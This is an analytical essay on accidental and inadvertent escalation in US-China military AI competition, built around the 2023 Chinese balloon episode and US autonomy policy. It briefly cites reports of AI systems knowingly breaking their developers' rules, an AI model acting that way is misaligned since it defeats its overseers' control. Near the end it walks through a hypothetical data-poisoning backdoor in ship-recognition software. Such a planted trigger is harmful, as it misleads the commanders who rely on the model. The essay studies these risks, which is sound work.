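# Accidents and miscalculation in US-China military AI competition, and what the 2023 balloon episode shows about escalation

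## What unintended escalation is, and where the two militaries use AI

Unintended escalation happens when a conflict grows beyond what the governments involved wanted. For example, a misfired missile could start a war, or a skirmish could spread because one side misread the other. This has long been a concern between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons and whose ships and aircraft operate close together in the western Pacific. Both militaries now use artificial intelligence to find targets and steer uncrewed vehicles, and both are quickly expanding its use. Analysts disagree about whether this makes an unwanted war more likely. They often cite the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023, an episode that involved no AI but showed how both governments reacted to an unplanned event.

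### One encounter, told three ways

Kinds of escalation differ in what the people in authority intended. In accidental escalation, a conflict grows because of an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a weapon fired by mistake. In inadvertent escalation, somebody intends an act but does not realize that it crosses a line that matters to the other side. In deliberate escalation, a government chooses to intensify the conflict.

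A hypothetical encounter shows the difference. An American destroyer sails past a reef in the South China Sea where China has built an airfield. A Chinese frigate follows, and its crew has launched an uncrewed motorboat that keeps cutting in toward the destroyer.

Suppose the destroyer's crew has set its short-range gun to fire automatically on anything the software classes as an incoming attack. The boat turns sharply, the software classes the turn as an attack run, and the gun fires before the watch officer can stop it. Some rounds continue past the boat and kill two sailors on the frigate, whose captain shoots back. Nobody ordered the first shots, so the escalation is accidental.

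Now suppose the gun doesn't fire. The American captain orders his crew to jam the boat's radio link, which he considers a mild way to keep it off. The same frequencies happen to carry data from the reef's air-defense radar. Commanders on the mainland lose the radar data while an American warship is nearby, take this for the start of an air strike, and launch fighters. This escalation is inadvertent because the captain meant to jam the boat's link but didn't know he would also cut off the radar.

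The escalation is deliberate if Beijing orders the frigate's crew to ram the destroyer with the boat because it wants the American voyages to stop, knowing that Washington may answer with force. In this case, everything works and everyone understands what they see.

Real crises would mix these kinds of escalation, so the labels fit single steps better than whole crises. In the version with the faulty gun, the first shots were an accident, but the frigate's captain chose to return fire, and any later order from either capital would also be a choice.

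### Miscalculation and crisis stability

Miscalculation is a decision based on a wrong estimate of the other side's intentions, strength or likely response. It can occur in different kinds of escalation. If Beijing orders the ramming because it expects Washington to back off, and Washington sinks the frigate instead, Beijing has both escalated deliberately and miscalculated. The misfiring gun involved no miscalculation at the start, since nobody had decided anything. AI could matter in either case, because software can fail on its own or give a bad estimate to a person who then makes the decision.

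The danger from any of this depends on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. In a hypothetical standoff where each fleet would lose a tenth of its ships by firing first and half by firing second, a commander who suspects that the other side is about to shoot has a strong reason to shoot now, even if he wants peace. He also knows that his opponent can make the same calculation. If the order of firing makes little difference to the losses, he can wait to find out whether the first shot was a mistake.

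Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office in 2023, uses a closely related idea. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a situation as stable when two sides that want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis, so war would start only if someone chose it. For nuclear powers, this depends largely on second-strike capability, meaning forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate. Horowitz expects a state that trusts its second strike to take fewer risks with AI in its nuclear forces than a state that doubts it.

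Some in China appear to have such doubts. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a policy brief on Chinese military writing, reports a fear that AI-assisted American surveillance could locate China's land- and sea-based launchers and expose them to precise nuclear or conventional strikes.

### What the AI does, and who has it

Five uses of AI bear on unintended escalation, and the person in charge stands in a different place in each.

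**Target recognition.** Software trained on earlier examples looks for patterns in images, radar returns or other sensor readings and produces a label, such as "probably a missile launcher", often with a confidence score. In most uses, an analyst or operator checks the label before anyone acts on it, but there may be nobody to check it on a drone that has lost its radio link. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials behind ten Pentagon weapons and tools, including some that identify battlefield targets automatically. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in all. Yuan lists target selection in the air, at sea and in space, along with the tracking of moving objects, among the areas where China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA),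 are increasing their efforts.

A **decision-support system** is software that sorts information or recommends actions for a commander, who makes the decision. It combines satellite and drone feeds with intelligence reports to produce a shared map, a list of possible targets or a suggested course of action. The commander is therefore judging a picture that the software has assembled. Psychologists call it automation bias when someone accepts such a picture despite other evidence that should raise doubt.

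The main American example is the Maven Smart System. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a formal program of record in March 2026, and in effect the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to link all its forces. According to the paper, Maven was designed for intelligence and targeting, and it does not plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time. Each service is building its own system beside it or on top of it. The PLA wants the same kind of tool. Yuan describes Chinese work on AI-enabled decision support, algorithms that predict how a battlefield will develop, and software that digests open-source text. Yuan says the benefits for the PLA include faster and more accurate data processing, a better picture of the battlefield, faster decisions,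 and support for rehearsals and war games.

**Autonomous vehicles and weapons.** An autonomous vehicle uses sensor data to steer itself through a mission, and a person can supervise it from far away. *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (Soldier Systems, 2026) gives the maker's account of a test on November 19, 2026. In that test, a Black Hawk helicopter steered around obstacles and assessed its own landing sites, while operators on the ground changed its mission in flight and could tell it to hold from more than 45 nautical miles away.

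An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person chooses when and where to switch it on, and can sometimes stop it. Navies have used a narrow form of this for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has put it in automatic mode. A drone that plans its own route, finds a target without GPS and chooses how to strike it is much harder to build. Bondar and Mande write that nobody had fielded a drone with all these abilities by mid-2026, and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. They also call the V2U "fully autonomous", so autonomy is evidently a matter of degree.

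Both countries are moving toward autonomous weapons. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China should speed up "the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". According to Yuan, the PLA is working on uncrewed ground, underwater and aerial vehicles and on robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million and then, CSIS reports, requested roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach its first operating capability by October 1, 2027. A new unified command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth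 can delegate powers he already has if legislation does not come. The Army plans to test an autonomous artillery battery and an autonomous watercraft company in I Corps, its corps for the Pacific.

In cyber operations, an AI system takes in information about a network and the software running on it. It may then list weaknesses, write working attack code or begin an intrusion. A person may approve every step or only set the goal. Yuan mentions PLA work on cyber security and on interference with communications. How far either military lets AI act alone inside the other's networks is secret, and there is little public evidence about it.

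Missile warning systems use heat readings from satellites and tracks from radars to alert a watch officer that a missile has launched, and to give its probable origin and target. The officer decides whether to believe the alert and whether to pass it to superiors. These systems belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. The officer's role matters a great deal because the officer can catch a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet system without any machine learning reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead. An AI version would have to learn from simulated attacks, as Horowitz points out, because there is no large set of real ones.

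The sources differ on how much AI is already in these systems. Yuan writes that nuclear-armed states are integrating it into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Horowitz thinks the integration is too recent for anyone to measure its effects. Both can be right, since "integrating" might mean anything from adding a maintenance tool to automating the system that warns of an attack, and neither government publishes enough to tell which.

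Much more is documented about the US military's use of AI than about the PLA's. Yuan relies heavily on Chinese military newspapers and journals, which are good evidence of what officers and scholars think about but weaker evidence of which systems units have or how well they work. Yuan judges that China has not overtaken the United States in military AI but is closing the gap fast. It remains unclear how much freedom the PLA gives its newest uncrewed systems to choose targets, and how much its commanders trust the software.

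### American rules on autonomous weapons

The United States has a written policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has been in force since January 25 of that year.

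DoD Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but "appropriate" leaves much open to interpretation. Governments have also not agreed on what human control, the broader requirement that a person make a decision or be able to stop it, demands in practice. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further instructions from its operator. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and a nearly identical group must approve it again before fielding.

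The exemptions matter most for encounters at sea. Operator-supervised weapons need no senior review if they defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment rather than people. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vessels on deployment are also exempt. The destroyer's gun in the invented encounter would fit the first exemption. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to an unarmed American drone boat that collided with a Chinese ship. It also excludes cyber capabilities. Horowitz, then still at the Pentagon, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed them.

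No one outside the department can say how much of a restraint the senior review has been. No weapon had needed to go through it as of 2019, according to Breaking Defense, and officials can waive it for urgent military need. In 2023 the Pentagon would not tell reporters whether any particular weapon had since been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

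In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline, as no new text had come to public notice by early December.

The dispute over what the update should contain is about how much of a system counts as the weapon. Officials distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether a machine or a person selects the target. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include the software that directs drones, since a program that assigns targets to a hundred drones may be making the choice that matters. They expect such software to assign targets without a human operator soon, though their paper is partly a case for faster adoption. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous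 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues instead for tightening the existing terms, which people routinely confuse.

In June 2026 a Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons that were more detailed than the House's and gave the Pentagon less discretion, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their final passage as uncertain. The Senate bill would also require reports of incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This requirement may be the bill's most useful part for anyone trying to learn from accidents.

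Practice looks looser than the written policy. Of the ten officials in the congressional auditors' survey, six said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment. The Pentagon division that teaches its responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

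### Where the two forces meet

The Taiwan Strait, about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, is the most dangerous place for an incident. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms Taiwan and has long avoided a firm promise either to defend it or to stay out. American warships pass through the strait, and Chinese ships and aircraft exercise around the island. In a crisis there, both sides would probably have forces ready for a large war, and the pressure to shoot first could be high.

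Encounters in the South China Sea involve smaller stakes but more parties. China claims most of the sea and has built airfields on reefs, and the US Navy sails past them to contest the claims. The Philippines, an American treaty ally, has outposts and fishing boats there, and Chinese coast guard ships confront them. A collision between a Chinese and a Philippine vessel could draw in the United States even if no American ship were present. A collision in the East China Sea could have a similar effect, because Japan, another ally, administers islands there that China also claims.

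American forces in the region depend on bases in allied countries, which gives an outsider a motive to stage or exploit an accident. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth whether the department had assessed that possibility, according to Gallego's office.

The two militaries also encounter each other under water, in orbit and inside computer networks, where lookouts cannot see the other side. In these places it can be hard to tell a fault from an attack, or to know who was responsible for an attack. Yuan cites a study that found China had placed sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity, with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines worldwide.

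People who accept most of these facts still disagree on three questions. The first is whether AI makes accidents more likely, because software fails in ways its users do not expect, or less likely, because it detects more and does not tire. The second is whether accidents escalate because of speed and confusion or because of the choices of leaders who want something from the crisis. The third is whether communication between the two governments helps or fails just when they need it.

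## The Chinese balloon over the United States in 2023

In late January and early February 2023, a Chinese balloon about 200 feet tall drifted across Alaska, western Canada and the American mainland. The US government called it a spy balloon, and the Chinese government called it a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. An American fighter jet shot it down off South Carolina on February 4, and no one was hurt. Over the next eight days, American pilots shot down three more objects, all probably harmless.

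### From the Aleutians to South Carolina

American commanders knew about the balloon six days before the public did. Glesby and Lackenbauer (2025), in *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America*, date the first warning to January 27. That day, the US command for the Pacific reported a balloon north of the Aleutian Islands to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that monitors the continent's airspace. The balloon had come from the Chinese island of Hainan. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, spoke the same day with General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Pilots then examined the balloon with their jets' targeting pods and found that it carried a large surveillance payload and no weapons, according to an NBC investigation that Fox News summarized.

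In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023), the transcript of a February 6 briefing, VanHerck says he had a good indication from the beginning that the object was a surveillance balloon. He let it pass because he could order a shot on his own authority only if he saw a hostile act, such as a missile launch, or hostile intent, such as a maneuver into a position to attack. The balloon was only drifting, so he kept Washington and Ottawa informed and continued to watch it.

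The balloon crossed Alaska and moved southeast over the Yukon and British Columbia. In the first public sighting, on January 31, the crew of an Air Canada flight from Vancouver to Winnipeg reported "a large balloon about 4,000 feet above them with something hanging from it". Later that day the balloon re-entered American airspace over Idaho and Montana, where the Air Force keeps nuclear missiles in silos around Malmstrom Air Force Base.

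On February 1, aviation authorities stopped air traffic within fifty miles of Billings, Montana, where residents had noticed a large white circle in the sky. President Biden wanted the balloon shot down that day, as Baldor reported in *US downs Chinese balloon, a flashpoint in US-China tensions* (2023). Milley, VanHerck and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin advised him to wait until it was over water. The payload was about the size of a regional airliner, and VanHerck worried that debris weighing hundreds or even thousands of pounds could fall on people. Waiting also gave American intelligence agencies several days to study the balloon's equipment and transmissions.

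Some officials had hoped to keep the balloon secret, even from Congress, according to NBC reporting quoted in Mediaite's *NBC News Report on Biden Admin Wanting to 'Conceal' Chinese Spy Balloon*. NBC broke the story on February 2. That afternoon the Pentagon gave reporters less than an hour's notice of a briefing on a "national security issue", according to the Washington Examiner's *China expresses surprise as 'spy balloon' floating over Montana casts shadow* (2023).

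The next day, China's foreign ministry said it regretted the airship's unintended entry into American airspace. Secretary of State Antony Blinken nevertheless postponed a trip to Beijing. The trip was part of an effort to rebuild contacts after Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a November meeting to resume several dialogues that China had cut off.

At 2:39 p.m. on February 4, an F-22 pilot fired a Sidewinder missile into the balloon at 58,000 feet, six miles off the South Carolina coast. VanHerck chose the distance because NASA had estimated that debris might spread six or seven miles. The wreckage sank in about 50 feet of water, and the military finished recovering it by February 16.

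### The call that Beijing declined

Within hours of the shootdown, Austin's office asked for a secure call with China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined. The Pentagon made this public on February 7, and its spokesman, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, said that lines of communication between the two militaries are "particularly important in moments like this" (Ruwitch, 2023, *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call*). Two days later, China's Defense Ministry said it had declined because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation and had seriously violated international norms by shooting the balloon down, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*.

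This hotline does not guarantee an immediate conversation. Under a 2008 agreement, one government requests a call or videoconference on encrypted lines, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, though the agreement allows them to talk immediately. Even if Wei had accepted, the conversation could have taken place two days after the missile hit.

The two governments explained the failure differently. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, told senators that China opens and shuts such channels to show whether it is pleased with the United States. The Chinese embassy told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Beijing had made its views known through its chargé d'affaires, who protested to senior State Department and White House officials on February 7. China also maintained that the balloon was civilian and that nobody should treat its flight as a military matter. A talk between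 defense ministers would have weakened that position, although Chinese officials also have older objections to crisis calls.

The two governments were therefore in contact that week, but not through their militaries. China had cut off defense talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and had not resumed them. A few weeks before the balloon, it had also refused Austin's request to talk about a Chinese fighter that had flown within 20 feet of an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea.

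China's early silence may have done more harm than its later refusal to take Austin's call. Kevin Chen of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, writes that Chinese officials at first did not answer American diplomats' questions while the balloon was still over the United States, and then shared information slowly. Chen thinks a quick call could have solved the problem, which seems optimistic because the balloon would still have been floating over missile silos in full view of the public. But a prompt and believable explanation might have saved Blinken's trip. By the time Austin asked to talk, the United States had already called off the trip and shot down the balloon.

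### What the balloon was, and who knew about it

On February 9, the Biden administration said that the balloon could collect electronic signals and belonged to a PLA-directed fleet that had targeted more than 40 countries. The administration cited photographs from U-2 spy planes, PBS NewsHour reported. VanHerck believed that the operators had deliberately steered the balloon into winds that would carry it over places China wanted to see.

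The Chinese foreign ministry said the balloon was a research airship, used mainly for meteorology. It said the airship had little ability to steer and westerly winds had carried it far from its planned course. The ministry also acknowledged that a second balloon had strayed over Latin America. Its tone hardened after the shootdown, which it called a "clear overreaction". Xu Xueyuan, the chargé d'affaires in Washington, said in March that the airship belonged to a Chinese company. She asked whether the United States now meant to shoot down every weather balloon, when the world launches nearly 1,000 a day.

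Each account is probably partly right. Glesby and Lackenbauer write that the debris included sensors that could collect signals intelligence. The Japan Times (2023) cites media reports that American analysts found both off-the-shelf American parts and sophisticated Chinese equipment for taking photos and videos, which does not fit a weather balloon. But in the Atlantic Council's *The balloon drama was a drill*, John Culver, a former CIA analyst of East Asia, writes that unnamed American officials later accepted that unusual high-altitude winds might have been responsible for the balloon's route, which is closer to China's explanation.

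Most of this evidence is consistent with a spy balloon that strayed off course. Its arrival over Montana would then have been an accident, although the surveillance program was deliberate. NBC reported that the operators sometimes steered the balloon in figure eights over sensitive sites, but Glesby and Lackenbauer describe the NBC reports as unverified. If the reports are correct, the operators may have taken advantage of a route they had not planned.

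It is also unclear how much the balloon collected. In April 2023, unnamed officials told NBC that it had gathered intelligence from several military sites despite American efforts to block it. On June 29, Ryder said the Pentagon had concluded that it "did not collect while it was transiting the United States". He added that the government had taken steps to limit any collection, according to DW's *Chinese spy balloon did not collect information, US says*. The Pentagon's finding deserves more weight because it is official and followed months of work on the debris. But neither the American nor the Canadian government has published that analysis, so outsiders cannot check it. Even if the finding is correct, the balloon may have been sent to collect intelligence.

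There is even less evidence on whether China's leaders knew about the flight. Biden told donors in June 2023 that Xi had been embarrassed because he did not know the balloon was there. Biden had access to intelligence, but he gave no evidence, and he was trying to improve relations at the time. China's conduct is consistent with his account. Its officials were slow to answer, they expressed regret before the shootdown, and the flight disrupted a visit that both governments had agreed to. None of this shows whether Xi knew nothing about the balloon flights or had approved them in general without hearing about this one.

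The possibility matters because many Americans read the balloon as a message or a plan from China's leaders. Representative Michael Turner, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, called the flight a crisis and said he believed China was trying to learn how to defeat the command and control of American nuclear weapons. In a military crisis, a president who believed this might mistake a stray balloon for preparation for a first strike.

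### Missed balloons and false alarms

At least four Chinese balloons had approached or crossed American territory before this one, three during Donald Trump's first term and one early in Biden's. NORAD did not detect any of them. Intelligence agencies identified the flights later and told VanHerck, who called the failure a "domain awareness gap".

The gap came partly from how NORAD used its radars. Radars pick up birds, weather and much else, so their software discards contacts outside certain ranges of altitude and speed. The speed ranges are called velocity gates, and NORAD had set them to find fast-moving bombers and missiles. A balloon drifts at the speed of the wind, so the software could discard it. Analysts did not routinely look at up to 98 percent of the raw data.

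After the shootdown, NORAD adjusted its radar filters to pick up slower and smaller objects, and its staff were on heightened alert. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023) records a February 12 briefing at which both changes came up. Dalton said there that the closer scrutiny might at least partly explain why NORAD was suddenly finding so many objects.

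The first of these appeared on ground radar on February 9, off the north coast of Alaska. It was about the size of a small car and floating at 40,000 feet. An F-22 pilot shot it down the next day near Deadhorse, and it fell onto the sea ice. Searchers never found it, so nobody knows what it was. The White House said it had no evidence of a link to China.

On February 11, Biden and Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ordered a small object over the Yukon shot down, and another F-22 pilot destroyed it with a missile that cost about $400,000. Searchers did not find this one either. Glesby and Lackenbauer think the most convincing theory is that it belonged to the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade, a hobby club. One of the club's balloons, which was 32 inches across and had cost less than $100, was on its seventh trip around the world when it sent its last signal from near the Alaskan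 coast, on a course toward the Yukon.

The third object was harder to find. On the evening of February 11, radar operators saw a contact near the Alberta-Montana border, and F-15 crews searched for it until dark but didn't find it. The operators lost it too, and NORAD called it an anomaly. Radar picked up what was probably the same object overnight, and it crossed Wisconsin and Michigan the next day at about 20,000 feet. An F-16 pilot fired at it over Lake Huron and missed, then hit it with a second missile. Wreckage washed up on the shore in March. Documents released in late 2024 traced it to a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment, and a Canadian air force document suggested that the object might have been a US National Weather Service balloon.

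Biden said on February 16 that there was no sign of a sudden increase in the number of objects over North America. NORAD had simply started to notice them. Three days earlier, Trudeau had told reporters that the timing of the four objects was no coincidence and that there was "some sort of pattern". The pattern came largely from the new radar settings, but according to Glesby and Lackenbauer, Trudeau never corrected the remark.

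When NORAD lowered the speed below which its software discards objects, it became less likely to miss spy balloons but more likely to pick up weather balloons, hobby balloons and birds. No speed cutoff can separate a spy balloon from a weather balloon, because both drift with the wind. Since harmless balloons are far more common, most of the extra contacts were bound to be harmless. NORAD missed at least four Chinese balloons under the old settings, and the only object its pilots shot down was the spy balloon on February 4. After the change, pilots shot down three objects in three days, and investigators have linked none of them to a foreign government.

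The military chose to shoot at the additional objects it detected, and it made that decision faster than it had with the balloon. At the February 12 briefing, a reporter asked why it had destroyed three unknown objects so quickly after letting a known Chinese spy balloon cross the country. Dalton answered that the balloon had flown well above air traffic and could have killed people if it fell on land, while the small objects were flying low enough to endanger airliners. This distinction is sensible, but she also said that officials had acted out of caution because they could not tell what the objects were. Politics probably played a part too, since Republicans had spent the week attacking Biden for waiting to shoot down the balloon.

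NORAD later got better at identifying radar contacts. Its staff now check hobby balloon websites and talk to enthusiasts, and they identify dozens of balloons a week without sending up fighters. In February 2024, pilots intercepted a balloon over Utah, saw a small box hanging from it, and left it alone after NORAD and aviation officials judged it harmless. More sensitive radar still picks up many harmless objects, but these lead to fewer mistakes if someone can identify them before anyone fires.

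### What changed and what did not

The episode did limited diplomatic damage. Blinken met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Munich on February 18 and told him that such a flight must never happen again. The State Department said afterward that China had still offered no credible explanation. Blinken did not travel to Beijing until June, and talks between the militaries took longer to resume.

The balloon made it harder for politicians in Washington to appear relaxed about China. Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell accused Biden of acting "too indecisively and then too late". Democrats defended the delay, arguing that an intact payload would be valuable to American intelligence. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to condemn the flight. Senators held a hearing on February 9, titled *The People's Republic of China's High Altitude Surveillance Efforts* (Senate Appropriations Committee,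 2023), and questioned VanHerck again in March about the gaps in his radar coverage.

On February 10, the Commerce Department also restricted exports to six Chinese aerospace organizations that it linked to the PLA's balloon program. The American components in the debris later prompted a wider review of export controls.

Apart from the shootdown, neither military used force against the other. China protested, refused a phone call and accused the United States of spying on other countries, but neither government moved forces toward a fight over the balloon. This is weak evidence that accidents in general stay small, because the balloon carried no crew and came down thousands of miles from the nearest Chinese forces. Beijing therefore had no deaths to avenge and no local commander who might have fired back.

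### The lessons people drew

Within weeks, people had drawn very different lessons from the balloon, most of which matched what they already wanted. VanHerck, who had long asked for better sensors, told an audience in March that the balloon had been "a great opportunity" for his commands to get attention they deserved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The head of the Office of Naval Intelligence called it a wake-up call for Americans, as Ziezulewicz reported in *Navy intel admiral says China balloon was wake-up call to Americans* (2023). The admiral also urged intelligence agencies to publish more evidence of China's bad intentions. McConnell saw a missed chance to strengthen deterrence, while Xu saw the affair as an example of American misperception.

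Culver and Chen both thought the lesson was about communication, but they disagreed about what to do. Culver wanted the two governments to restore regular official meetings before a larger crisis, and not treat them as a reward for good behavior. He compared the balloon with the collision of an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. The two governments settled that crisis in eleven days even though a Chinese pilot had died and China was holding 24 Americans, and Culver doubted they could do it again. Chen expected China to cancel any new official talks in the next dispute, as it had canceled the old ones. He preferred to start with unofficial meetings that build trust, and to keep the hotline for true emergencies.

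On March 2, the Washington research institute CNAS published a commentary linking the balloon to AI. *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) argues that the balloon exposed how fragile relations were and how easily accidents and miscalculation could disturb them. It adds that if a 200-year-old technology could do this, AI would bring further risks, because it can cause accidents and people may trust it too much. The commentary calls on both governments to go beyond separate statements and develop shared confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

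The comparison works well for the question of intent. In both cases, an uncrewed machine turns up somewhere it should not be, and its owner says it went there by accident. The other government has good reason to doubt this, particularly if the machine was built for spying or fighting. AI would probably make the doubt worse, because the owner's explanation would be harder to check. Outside meteorologists could compare China's claim about the wind with weather data, but to check a claim that a drone's software had failed, American investigators would need its code and records, which the PLA would be very reluctant to share.

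The radar episode is an even closer match. Software that labels a boat as an attacker or a fishing vessel also needs a cutoff, and the people who set it face the same choice between missed threats and false alarms. They may change it in a hurry after an embarrassing miss, as NORAD did.

The balloon episode is little evidence of whether people trust machines too much, because no program recommended a shot and officials sent pilots to look at the radar contacts before deciding what to do. When the F-15 crews found nothing over Montana, nobody fired. Unlike a stray balloon, a software fault can also spread, because every drone with the same program may make the same mistake on the same day.

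The largest difference is the time available to decide. Biden's advisers had days to study an unarmed object that moved with the wind, and could wait for it to reach empty water. The captain of a destroyer in the Taiwan Strait might have less than a minute to judge an approaching drone, with armed Chinese ships nearby. A hotline that allows 48 hours for a reply would be too slow to help him decide whether to fire.

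## The case that military AI makes unintended war more likely

Some writers on military AI expect future incidents to unfold much faster than the balloon episode, with software making or shaping some of the decisions. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the research institute CNAS, made an early version of this argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, applied it to the United States and China in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020). A policy brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, extends it to software that advises commanders and political leaders.

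People who think military AI makes unintended war more likely argue that AI fails in ways its users don't expect, and that such failures are most dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers. CSET describes how technical failures could lead to accidental, inadvertent or deliberate escalation. A cyberattack that uses AI could spread further than the attackers planned. Badly trained software could give a commander false information, leading him to take a step he didn't know would escalate the conflict. Officials who discover that an enemy has tampered with their software may stop trusting it to protect their forces and, if war already looks close, may decide to attack first. Militaries want AI because it reduces uncertainty, but they then have to worry about whether the AI itself is working.

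### Failure outside the training data

Machine-learning software works well as long as new cases resemble its training examples. Engineers call a system brittle if its accuracy collapses on unfamiliar cases. Johnson repeats an example from Arati Prabhakar, a former head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of an algorithm that labeled a baby holding a toothbrush as a baby with a baseball bat. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a supervisor might not think to check for it.

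Armed forces have the least data on the events that matter most to them, such as a nuclear attack, and the simulations they use instead may not resemble real events. Horowitz and Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) warns that systems trained on inadequate data are often unreliable. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions.

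A wrong label could become a political problem in a few steps. In a hypothetical case, American software has learned to recognize ships around Taiwan from five years of ordinary traffic. A typhoon changes course, and 400 Chinese fishing boats run for shelter near an island that Taiwan holds. The closest match in the training data is an exercise by China's maritime militia, so the software labels the boats as militia. An analyst with a briefing in twenty minutes passes the label on, and Washington orders aircraft in Japan into the air. Beijing knows the boats are fleeing a storm, so it looks for another reason for the American flights. Each government then has what looks like evidence of the other's hostile plans.

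Autonomous weapons can also repeat a mistake before anyone intervenes. Scharre measures a system's damage potential by the harm it could do before a person corrects it. If a weapon needs approval for each attack, an operator who notices a fault can stop it after one mistake. A fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same software could do the same.

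An AI system can also cause trouble without malfunctioning. Sailors can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" even in situations their orders didn't cover. Language models can now interpret such an instruction, although CNAS said in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not understand guidance this broad. But a system that understands a rule may still break it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites recent incidents in which AI systems knowingly broke rules set by their developers.

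Militaries have good reasons to avoid brittle weapons, since a gun that fires at a harmless boat may also miss the missile that sinks the ship. The U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) argued that well-designed and well-tested AI weapons could reduce accidental attacks. People misidentify targets too, so software should be compared with sailors who get tired and make mistakes. The commission may well be right about narrow tasks that crews can rehearse thousands of times. Its argument is weaker for rare events, because nobody can measure how software performs in a kind of crisis that has never happened.

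### When an enemy causes the failure

A weapon has opponents who want it to fail, unlike a nuclear power plant, whose operators all want it to run safely. Opponents can break into a weapon's software, feed false data to its sensors (spoofing), or study its behavior and exploit the patterns they find, which Scharre calls behavioral hacking.

Data poisoning corrupts software while it is still being trained. An attacker might slip photographs of landing craft into the training set, each showing a small painted mark on the hull and labeled "ferry". The software would learn to identify ships with that mark as ferries. Testers who had no photographs of marked ships would not notice the error, and months later a fleet of marked landing craft would appear on the map as ferries. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that such methods turn an army's reliance on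 autonomy into a weakness its enemy can target.

Finding the tampering could be more dangerous than the tampering itself. Suppose American engineers discover the painted-mark trick two days into a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They don't know how long it has been there or which other programs have similar flaws. Commanders who were willing to wait because they trusted their warning systems can no longer count on seeing an attack coming. CSET describes this path to deliberate escalation, which can occur without any weapon malfunctioning.

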